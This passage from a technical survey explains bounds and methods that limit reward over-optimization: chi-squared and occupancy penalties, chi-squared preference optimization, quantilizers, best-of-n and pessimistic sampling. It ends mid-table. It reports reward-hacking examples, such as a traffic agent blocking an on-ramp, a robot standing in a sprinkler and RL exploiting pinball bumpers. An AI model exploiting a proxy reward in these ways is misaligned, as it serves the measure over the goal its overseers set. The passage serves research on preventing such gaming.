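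Scale each policy's occupancy measure to add up to 1, so that it becomes a probability distribution $\mu$ over states and actions, and write $\mu_0$ for the base policy's. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average squared distance of the probability ratio from 1:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\left[\left(\frac{\mu}{\mu_0}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Let $G$ be a policy's gain in true value over the base policy and $\hat G$ its gain in proxy value, each in standard deviations of the reward concerned under the base policy. If the policy does nothing that the base policy never does, then

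$$G\ \ge\ \frac{\hat G-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}.$$

To prove this, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus a remainder $e$, which has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$ and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Averaging over the new policy's behavior gives $\hat G=\rho G+\mathbb{E}_\mu[e]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

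$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[e]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\left[\left(\frac{\mu}{\mu_0}-1\right)e\right]\le\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sqrt{1-\rho^2},$$

and rearranging gives the bound.

With $\rho=0.6$ and $\chi^2=1$, the subtracted term is 0.8. A proxy gain of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of about 0.17. With a proxy gain of 0.5, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. A policy that maximizes the right-hand side can't do worse than the base policy, because the right-hand side is zero for the base policy.

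Liu and colleagues derive a sharper bound by splitting the true reward instead of the proxy. The function $\mu/\mu_0-1$ has length $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and its component along the proxy is $\hat G$. Only $\sqrt{\chi^2-\hat G^2}$ is left over to affect the part of the true reward that the proxy misses, so

$$G\ \ge\ \rho\,\hat G-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\hat G^2}.$$

This is the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. It is positive exactly when the first bound is, and in those cases it is larger (0.19 instead of 0.17 in the example). For a given divergence, the policy with the highest proxy gain maximizes both objectives, so their optimal policies come from the same set and differ only in how far they are from the base policy.

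The five-output example has only one step, so an occupancy measure is just the output probabilities. For best-of-n under proxy A, where the correlation is 0.93, the bounds give the following gains in standard deviations.

| Samples $n$ | $\chi^2$ | Proxy gain | First bound | Exact worst case | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
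| 16 | 6.3 | 1.69 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 26 | 1.93 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 256 | 106 | 2.07 | −1.85 | −1.79 | −0.37 |

The exact worst case is highest at $n=8$, which is also the number of samples that gives the highest true value. The previous section's bound for errors of limited size could not certify any improvement at $n=8$.

Developers still have to know the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy's behavior is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1-\epsilon$. Measuring that error requires true rewards for a sample of behavior, and a sample can miss the rare outputs that matter most. In this example, a sample of 100 outputs from the base policy has a 61% chance of missing output $e$.

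### Real gains that the bound can't certify

The bound can also rule out a useful change. Suppose three cases are equally common under the base policy: the agent has a choice and acts well, it has the same choice and acts badly, or it has no choice. The true rewards are 1, −1 and 0, and the proxy's are 1, 0 and −1, which gives a correlation of 0.5. If the agent always acted well, true value would rise by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.41. But the first bound is −0.60, and it stays negative for smaller steps in the same direction because the proxy gain and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ shrink in proportion. Maximizing the bound therefore keeps the base policy and gives up the whole improvement.

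This example is a special case of a construction by Laidlaw and colleagues, who show that such cases exist at every correlation between 0 and 1. Much of the proxy's variance here comes from a situation the agent can't influence. A reward model that mostly distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones has the same weakness.

### Actions or visited states

The guarantee requires a penalty on visited states and actions together. Penalizing only changes in actions is easier, because developers can compute both policies' action probabilities directly, but small changes in actions can add up to a large change in the states the agent visits.

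One of the test environments simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. The agent sets insulin doses, the true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, and the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes actions close to the base policy's. But the shortfalls accumulate, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range, which rarely happens under the base policy.

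A simpler case shows how small an action penalty can be even when true value falls. An agent spends 80% of its time in states that the proxy scores correctly. It divides the rest equally between a good state and a bad one, whose scores the proxy swaps, so the correlation is 0.6. At each step in the good state, the base policy has a 1% chance of moving to the bad state, which the agent can't leave. A new policy raises this chance to 2%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time in the bad state rises from 10% to 13.3%. True value falls by 0.066 standard deviations and the proxy rises by the same amount. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions averages only 0.00026 nats per step, so an action penalty with a coefficient of 1 would offset almost none of the proxy gain. The occupancy penalty in the first bound is 0.119, which exceeds the proxy gain, so the objective with that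 penalty is higher for the base policy.

As the discount factor approaches 1 and the chance of leaving shrinks in proportion, the action divergence goes to zero but the loss of true value does not. Laidlaw and colleagues use this case to prove that no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. The proof covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, under any scaling.

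For a language model that gives one answer to each prompt, penalizing divergence in actions is identical to penalizing divergence in visited states. Even if each token counts as a separate action, the two KL penalties are still equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Action and state penalties can differ when a model holds a conversation or uses tools, because the user's replies and the tools' results also affect which states it reaches.

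### KL or chi-squared

If a policy produces, with probability $\epsilon$, outputs whose base probability is $p$, its KL divergence from the base policy is about $\epsilon\log(\epsilon/p)$ and its chi-squared divergence is about $\epsilon^2/p$. In the most extreme power-law case from the previous section, $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $p$ is $10^{-18}$, so the KL divergence is 0.035 nats and the chi-squared divergence is $10^{12}$.

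Chi-squared blocks such exploits because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz step in the proof, optimization can raise the average error by at most the error's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A chi-squared limit therefore caps the damage whenever the error has finite variance. If the variance is infinite, the limit can fail too. For example, with $p=u^{-1.5}$ for a proxy score of $u$, and $\epsilon=u^{-0.8}$, the proxy gain $u^{0.2}$ grows without bound as $u$ increases, while the chi-squared divergence, about $u^{-0.1}$, shrinks to zero.

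The same inequality also limits improvement, so with a chi-squared divergence of 1, true value can rise by at most one standard deviation (measured under the base policy), however good the proxy is. If the base policy gives a particular excellent answer once in a thousand tries, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 999.

Changing the penalty changes which policies the optimizer passes through. In a one-step problem, a chi-squared penalty reweights outputs by a linear function of their proxy scores, where KL uses an exponential one, and it drops outputs whose scores are too low. Under proxy A in the five-output example, the best policy on the chi-squared path reaches a true value of 0.761, compared with 0.666 on the KL path and 0.680 for best-of-8. At its best point, the KL path boosts the bad rare output $e$ about 3.3 times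 as much as the good output $c$, while the chi-squared path boosts it 1.6 times as much. Under proxy B, true value falls from the start with either penalty.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the glucose simulator and four other settings:

- In a traffic simulator, the true reward is a short average commute and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, a controlled car stops on a highway on-ramp and holds up everyone behind it, so that traffic on the highway can move faster.
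- In a simulated pandemic, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered.
- In an RLHF task, a 70-million-parameter reward model is the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one stands in for the true reward.

Most of the base policies imitate an existing controller or strategy. Outside RLHF, the researchers could not compute occupancy measures exactly, so they trained a discriminator network to distinguish the new policy's behavior from the base policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of $\mu/\mu_0$. They subtracted a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy and alternated between updating the discriminator and the policy, using PPO for the policy. To keep training stable, they clipped the penalty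 and discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the divergence. As a result, the penalty on the rarest behavior may have been weaker than the theory prescribes.

The table gives the median true value over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Occupancy here means visits to state-action pairs.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
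|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action | 6.86 |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

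In the glucose task, every penalty prevented disaster, but neither action penalty beat the base policy at any coefficient tested. Penalizing divergence in visited states (occupancy) recovered most of the gain from training on the true reward. Almost all of that improvement came from comparing visited states instead of actions, and using chi-squared instead of KL added little. In the tomato task, the choice of divergence mattered more.

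In the pandemic task, the occupancy chi-squared penalty achieved only about 11% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. Penalizing changes in states alone did better, and the KL version of that penalty did best, at −10.24. In the traffic task, however, penalizing states alone with chi-squared barely beat the base policy.

In RLHF, KL and chi-squared had similar median win rates, but KL was less reliable. GPT-4o mini compared the trained policies' answers with the base policy's. The five chi-squared runs won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons. The KL runs had a median of 51.5%, but one won only 11.9%. The researchers did not train on the larger reward model's score because a policy could exploit that model too.

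### Choosing the strength without the true reward

The researchers chose the best coefficients by looking at true reward, which developers can't do in practice, so the results for other coefficients better indicate what developers could expect. In RLHF, chi-squared beat the base policy at five of the nine coefficients tested, spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so at only two.

In theory, the coefficient should be $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. In the glucose task, this is about 0.022 if the correlation $\rho$ is 0.9, and the nearest tested value gave a good result of −50.9. If $\rho$ is 0.5, it is about 0.043, and the nearest tested value gave −113.3, far worse than the base policy. The objective's maximum can't be worse than the base policy if the coefficient is large enough, so the problem is probably in the estimated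 penalty or the training.

Liu and colleagues instead trained policies for several assumed correlations and kept the one with the best worst-case return. This selected correlations of 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both tomatoes and RLHF. The procedure doesn't use the true reward or estimate the true correlation. Each assumed correlation allows a different set of possible true rewards, so the worst cases are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful when the correlation is unknown.

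Liu and colleagues also found that the original training method updated the discriminator too little. Some policies still visited states that the base policy never did, where neither bound applies. Training the discriminator for longer reduced these visits and improved worst-case returns under the original objective too, so part of their method's advantage comes from better estimation. The discriminator detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they caution that it may have missed some. Their bound on the error of the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes up to 16 times as much data.

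A second version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commute time. This assumption rules out implausible worst cases and shows which features a policy is most vulnerable to. This version did best against rewards built from the features used in training, but it did worse when the test included features missing from training.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

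Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the chi-squared penalty to training directly on preference comparisons. DPO represents a reward as $\beta\log z$, where $z=\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Their method, *chi-squared preference optimization*, changes this to

$$\hat r(y)=\beta\,(z+\log z)+\text{constant}$$

and clips extreme differences between the two answers. The new $z$ term comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, without which developers could not recover the reward from the policy.

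If rewards have a range of $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an output's probability by up to $e^{R/\beta}$, and the best policy under the combined penalty by at most $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a score of 1 to an answer with a base probability of 1 in 10,000, and 0 to everything else. The best policy under the KL penalty gives that answer 69% of the time, compared with 0.09% under the combined penalty.

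The guarantee comes from the same inequality as before. If a reward model's typical error on the base policy's answers is $\varepsilon$, its average error under another policy is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $C=1+\chi^2$. A chi-squared penalty subtracts about $\beta C$, and

$$\varepsilon\sqrt C-\beta C\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

for every $C$. However far the policy moves, the error it can exploit beyond the penalty stays bounded. KL grows too slowly to have this effect. For a policy that always gives an answer of base probability $p$, the possible error grows like $1/\sqrt p$ but KL only like $\log(1/p)$.

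Huang and colleagues prove that with $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, regret relative to any chosen policy is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the value for that policy. With enough comparisons, the learned policy therefore does at least nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. DPO's guarantees depend instead on the worst-covered policy it might learn. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. They also prove that no algorithm can offer a comparable guarantee when preferences can be circular.

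An example with four possible answers illustrates the difference. With $n=100$, the base policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. It gives each of two rare answers 0.5% of the time and a worthless answer otherwise. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but the data contain neither, and the fitted reward model swaps their values. The base policy's true value is 0.255. At $\beta=0.1$, the DPO policy's value falls to 0.20, while the chi-squared policy's reaches 0.47. The DPO policy does worse because it gives the bad rare answer 60% of the time. The chi-squared policy's advantage is smaller when each method uses its best $\beta$, with values of about 0.42 for DPO and 0.48 for chi-squared.

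In their experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | Chi-squared version | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

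DPO and the new method did about equally well in the standard setup, with $\beta=0.05$ and one pass. The large differences appeared when the penalty was too weak or training went on too long. The comparison also somewhat favors the new method, because at the same $\beta$ that method applies DPO's KL penalty and adds a second penalty.

Tolerance of a poorly chosen $\beta$ is still valuable, since Huang and colleagues know of no way to find the best value from the data. Their default $\beta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but it makes the regret bound proportional to $C$ instead of $\sqrt C$. For a policy with $C=9$, the bound is three times as large.

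### Penalizing only unfamiliar behavior

Both divergences penalize every departure from the base policy, including a shift toward answers that the reward model scores accurately. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* penalizes only tokens that would not occur at that point in the reward model's training data. A single network predicts both the reward and the next token in that data. The algorithm uses the ordinary estimate of a token's long-run value if the data support that token, and the lowest possible value otherwise.

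The researchers tested whether support predicts the proxy's accuracy by comparing its preferences with a gold model's. The two agreed on 75.91% of comparisons involving supported answers but only 58.10% of those involving unsupported ones, against a chance rate of 50% for both. Unsupported answers also became more common as training continued.

They prove that for policies using only supported tokens, the method leaves the estimated values of those tokens unchanged, and that training converges to the best supported policy. That policy is best as measured by the proxy, which still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported comparisons. The theory also treats a token as unsupported only if its probability is exactly zero, which almost never happens in a language model, so developers need to choose a cutoff.

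True reward can depend heavily on the cutoff. In the five-output example, suppose an optimizer maximizes proxy A over all outputs whose base probability is above a cutoff. A cutoff of 1% excludes only $e$, so the optimizer chooses $d$, which has a true reward of 0.4. A cutoff of 5% also excludes $d$, so the optimizer chooses $c$, whose true reward of 0.9 is the highest available and more than any policy on the KL or chi-squared path achieves. A cutoff of 20% also excludes $c$, so the optimizer chooses $b$, with a true reward of 0.5. Under proxy B, the optimizer chooses the worthless output $a$ at all three cutoffs, because $a$ is the base policy's most common output.

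## Selecting among samples: quantilizers and best-of-n

The KL and chi-squared penalties limit a policy's average departure from the base policy. A stricter restriction caps how much more likely any single output can be under the policy than under the base policy. Developers can impose this cap without training, by drawing samples from the base policy and choosing among them. The cap limits the damage from proxy errors, whichever outputs they affect, as long as the base policy rarely produces those outputs.

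### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy score, keeps the highest-scoring ones until their base probabilities add up to $q$, and samples from them in proportion to those probabilities. At $q=1$ it is the base policy, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring output the base policy can produce.

Each output that the quantilizer keeps becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, and the others get probability zero. For any cost $c(y)$ that is never negative, whether or not anyone knows what it is,

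$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c]=\sum_y\pi_q(y)\,c(y)\le\frac1q\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,c(y)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

Suppose $q=0.01$ and the base policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions. The quantilizer then causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 decisions. If each disaster loses 1,000 units of value, the expected loss per decision rises from 0.001 to at most 0.1, and the quantilizer is worth using if its other gains exceed this increase. But if the base policy makes some harmful mistake 2% of the time, the quantilizer could make it every time without violating the bound.

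To get a guarantee about true value, let the cost be the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward. If the proxy never understates it, and the average overstatement under the base policy is $k$, then

$$V(\pi_q)\ge\hat V(\pi_q)-\frac kq.$$

This holds even for heavy-tailed errors, provided their average is finite. A KL limit does not guarantee this, and a chi-squared limit does so only if the errors have finite variance. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is only $\log(1/q)$, or 4.6 nats at $q=0.01$. Another policy with the same divergence could spend a tenth of its probability on outputs that are $10^{20}$ times as likely as under the base policy. In the five-output example with proxy A, the best quantilizer ($q=0.2$) has a true value of 0.79, which is higher than that of the best policy on either the KL or the chi-squared path.

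### Best-of-n and the sense in which quantilizers are optimal

Best-of-$n$ can return an output $y$ only if at least one of the $n$ draws produced it, which happens with probability at most $n\,\pi_0(y)$. The cost bound therefore holds with $n$ in place of $1/q$, so best-of-100 has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with $q=0.01$.

Under the same cap, the quantilizer's average output is at the 99.5th percentile of proxy scores, compared with the 99th for best-of-100. No policy within the cap can do better, because maximizing the proxy means raising the probabilities of the top-scoring outputs to their limits before using any others. Developers can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 10,000 samples and choosing at random among the best 100. This procedure also makes no output more than 100 times as likely as in a single draw, so drawing more samples doesn't necessarily increase optimization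 pressure.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers have the best worst case, a result that Carey (2019) restates in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Suppose developers know only the average hidden cost $k$. For any policy, the entire cost might lie on the output whose probability it multiplies most. If that factor is $t$, the expected cost is then $tk$, so the policy can't guarantee more than $\hat V-tk$. The quantilizer with $q=1/t$ has the highest proxy value among policies with that $t$, so some quantilizer always has the best guarantee.

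The same argument counts against methods that settle on one output. The essay *when to use quantilization* notes that an agent maximizing a weighted sum of the proxy and the log of the base probability usually chooses a single action. The base policy may give that action a tiny probability, in which case the agent multiplies that probability by an enormous factor. The KL-penalized policy from earlier sections avoids this particular problem because it keeps randomizing.

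### When copying or maximizing has the better guarantee

The proxy may also understate the true reward of some outputs. If it does so by at most $c$, and $k$ is now the average net overstatement under the base policy, Carey shows that the guarantee falls by a further $(1/q-1)\,c$, which is $99c$ at $q=0.01$. It falls because underrated outputs may have been offsetting overrated ones in the base policy's average, and the quantilizer may drop the underrated ones.

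Suppose instead that the true reward can exceed the proxy without limit but fall short of it by at most $c$. The quantilizer might drop every output whose true reward exceeds the proxy, so in the worst case its true reward is $c$ below its proxy value. Fully maximizing the proxy has the same worst-case shortfall but a higher proxy value. Either maximizing or copying the base policy then has the best guarantee. If the errors are unlimited in both directions, only copying has any guarantee. Quantilization is therefore best suited to tasks where the true reward can be far below the proxy but not far above it.

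### Repeated choices

The factor $1/q$ applies to each choice, so the factors can multiply over a sequence. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions and causes a disaster only if it takes a certain kind of action every time. The base policy takes that action independently 10% of the time, so it causes a disaster once in 10 billion sequences. If the proxy ranks that action highest, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ at each decision takes it all ten times. *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she was a researcher, says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

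Quantilizing whole ten-step plans, again with $q=0.1$, would keep the probability of disaster below one in a billion. But the agent would then choose from the top tenth of plans, which is much weaker selection than choosing from the top tenth at every step.

If the hidden cost is a sum of costs incurred in particular states, a better option is to cap how much more often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. This is enough because the same one-line proof works for occupancy measures. Maximizing the proxy under such a cap is a linear program over occupancy measures, which is easy to solve in small environments. The cap doesn't help with costs that depend on a combination of steps, as in the ten-decision example.

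### The base distribution and the choice of q

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution. For this distribution, MIRI suggests using the probability that a person would take each action. Carey assumes that the teacher properly demonstrates anything left out of the explicit objective. If the base policy is a learned imitation of people, the quantilizer inherits the errors that Cohen and colleagues describe and can multiply them by $1/q$.

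Choosing $q$ requires some idea of $k$, which is assumed to be unknown. If $k=0.001$, lowering $q$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the deduction from 0.1 to 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes quantilization as risky for this reason, since lowering $q$ seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the quantilizer fails, which may happen suddenly.

Even with perfect knowledge of $k$, there may be little to gain. Suppose excellent outputs and exploits each make up 0.1% of the base policy's outputs, and the proxy ranks the exploits first. With $q=0.002$ the quantilizer produces each half of the time, and with a smaller $q$ it produces mostly exploits. A larger $q$ makes both rarer in the same proportion. If an exploit does more harm than an excellent output does good, it's better to use the base policy unchanged. By contrast, if 10% of outputs are excellent and only 0.01% are exploits,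 a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ produces excellent outputs 99.9% of the time. As *When to use quantilization* points out, some actions have to be both fairly common and much better than average.

*Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer able to build or modify other agents has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI's summary partly answers this by noting that the quantilizer will rarely hand decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. The answer still depends on the base distribution, since the quantilizer may hand over decisions up to $1/q$ times as often as the base policy would.

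### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents that observe false rewards in some states, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. They prove that if there is no limit on which rewards can be false, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible. The proof pairs each environment with another in which the true rewards are reversed but the agent observes the same thing.

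They then assume that at most a fraction $f$ of the states are corrupt and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that high true rewards are common, meaning that for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$. Even under these assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have nearly the worst possible regret. A Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can also have nearly the worst possible regret, because it cannot learn which states are corrupt.

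Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. At least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most $f/(1-\delta)$. Otherwise the agent earns at least $\delta$ per step. The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt f$, which bounds the regret per step by

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt f\right)^2.$$

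If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06, on a scale where the maximum reward is 1. Randomizing helps when corruption occurs in exactly the states that a maximizer prefers, because it makes the agent's choice hard to predict. Everitt and colleagues note that it would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random.

The result depends on sampling among states. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a single action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state, whose observed reward is slightly higher. An agent that randomizes over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that randomizes over the two states ends up there half the time. When an agent can't stay in one state, they have it choose among policies that earn their rewards in separate sets of states. The bound for this version can be much weaker, and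 they present it for theoretical purposes only because finding those policies is computationally infeasible.

### Experiments on quantilizers

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple agent in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest had 0.1. They compared the agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with a softmax version of Q-learning that takes higher-valued actions more often instead of nearly always taking the best. The table gives average true reward over 100 runs. The last row gives the expected true reward from choosing at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

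| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Random choice among high scorers | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The quantilizer did far better on average, but individual runs varied widely because the agent makes one choice and sticks with it. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so the rule doesn't explain why the higher thresholds did so badly with one goal tile.

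Carey tested quantilizers on harder tasks by training networks to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In Mountain Car, the true goal was to reach the finish quickly, and the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to move forward, and the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which earns points indefinitely.

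In all three tasks, reinforcement learning exploited the proxy and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. But only the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was Video Pinball, the only task in which the proxy could never understate the true reward, and so the one where the theory predicted that quantilizers would succeed. Small samples may be part of the reason they didn't. The top 1% of demonstrations is 38 of 3,835 in Hopper but only about 4 of 380 in Video Pinball, and a network trained on so few examples may not reproduce the intended distribution.

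### Coverage and the regret of best-of-n

The cost bound compares a policy with the base policy. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) instead compare selection with a good policy $\pi^*$ and ask how much true value it loses. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and that the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers is $\varepsilon$.

The answer depends on *coverage*, which measures how readily the base policy produces the answers that $\pi^*$ would give:

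$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],\qquad C_\infty=\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Lower values mean better coverage. $C$ is the average ratio, equal to one plus the chi-squared divergence, and $C_\infty$ is the largest ratio. Both equal $1/q$ for a quantilizer, but they can be very different for other policies. For example, if $\pi^*$ doubles the probability of nearly all of its answers but raises the probability of one answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, then $C$ is about 3 and $C_\infty$ is 1,000.

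Huang and colleagues first prove a limit on every method. Given only samples from the base policy, their probabilities and their proxy scores, no amount of computation can guarantee a regret below $\tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt C$, for $C$ of at least 16. For best-of-n with enough samples, they show that regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{RC\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n.$$

The first term reflects the chance that none of the samples is as good as what $\pi^*$ would produce. The second comes from selecting with an imperfect proxy. Best-of-n makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is in a single sample, so by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, the proxy's average error on the selected answers is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$.

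If $R=1$, $C=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.0025$, then ignoring constants and logarithms, both terms are 0.05 with 400 samples, which is the best balance. With 40,000 samples the first term almost vanishes, but the second is 0.5, half the range of the reward. The theoretical limit is of the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, or 0.011. A better proxy widens the relative gap between the bound and this limit. Reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold lowers the limit tenfold, but the bound for the best $n$ falls only by a factor of 4.6, because it is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

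A sharper proof couldn't remove the problem, because for any large $n$, Huang and colleagues construct a case with good coverage $C$ in which the regret is about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. They also show that for every $n$, some case has regret of at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

Best-of-n matches the limit, up to a logarithmic factor, if the base policy covers $\pi^*$ in the strict sense. With about $C_\infty\log(R/\varepsilon)$ samples, the regret is on the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\infty\log(R/\varepsilon)}$. The chance of missing a suitable answer then falls exponentially with $n$, so $n$ can stay small enough that the proxy's errors don't dominate. When $C_\infty$ is far larger than $C$, the guarantee is of little use.

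### A sampler that does not degrade

In best-of-n, one number controls both the amount of computation and the optimization pressure. *InferenceTimePessimism*, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, separates them. It samples from the solution to the chi-squared-penalized objective,

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\left\{0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm has two stages:

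1. Draw $n$ answers and find the $\lambda$ for which the average weight, $\max\{0,(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta\}$, is 1.
2. Draw $n$ more answers and go through them in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. An answer with the maximum score $R$ is always accepted. Return the first accepted answer, or one further draw if there is none.

For example, suppose the first stage draws four answers with scores 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. With $\beta=0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the weights are 0, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8. The second stage then accepts answers with these scores with probabilities 0, 0.44, 0.78 and 1. With $\beta=0.05$, $\lambda$ is 0.8, so only answers scoring above 0.8 can be accepted.

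Once $n$ exceeds roughly $R/\beta$, up to a logarithm, further samples only make the approximation to $\pi_\beta$ more accurate. The regret is then at most of the order of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt C+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta},$$

however large $n$ becomes. Setting $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ makes all three terms equal and matches the limit on every method, up to a constant. In the numerical example, this takes about 1,800 samples and gives a bound of 0.03. A $\beta$ ten times too large or too small raises the bound to 0.12. Developers still have to guess $\beta$, since they know neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C$ exactly, but they can't make matters worse by sampling more. Strictly speaking, it is the guarantee that doesn't degrade. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that performance may fall with $n$ if it starts out above the guaranteed level.

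The chi-squared penalty also makes this kind of sampling practical, whereas matching a KL-penalized policy in the same way can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with $R/\beta$.

They compared the two methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and exam questions in mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU). The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the base policy, Phi-3-Mini, for four reward models in order of size. The first number in each cell is for InferenceTimePessimism and the second is for best-of-8,192.

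| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | Armo (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
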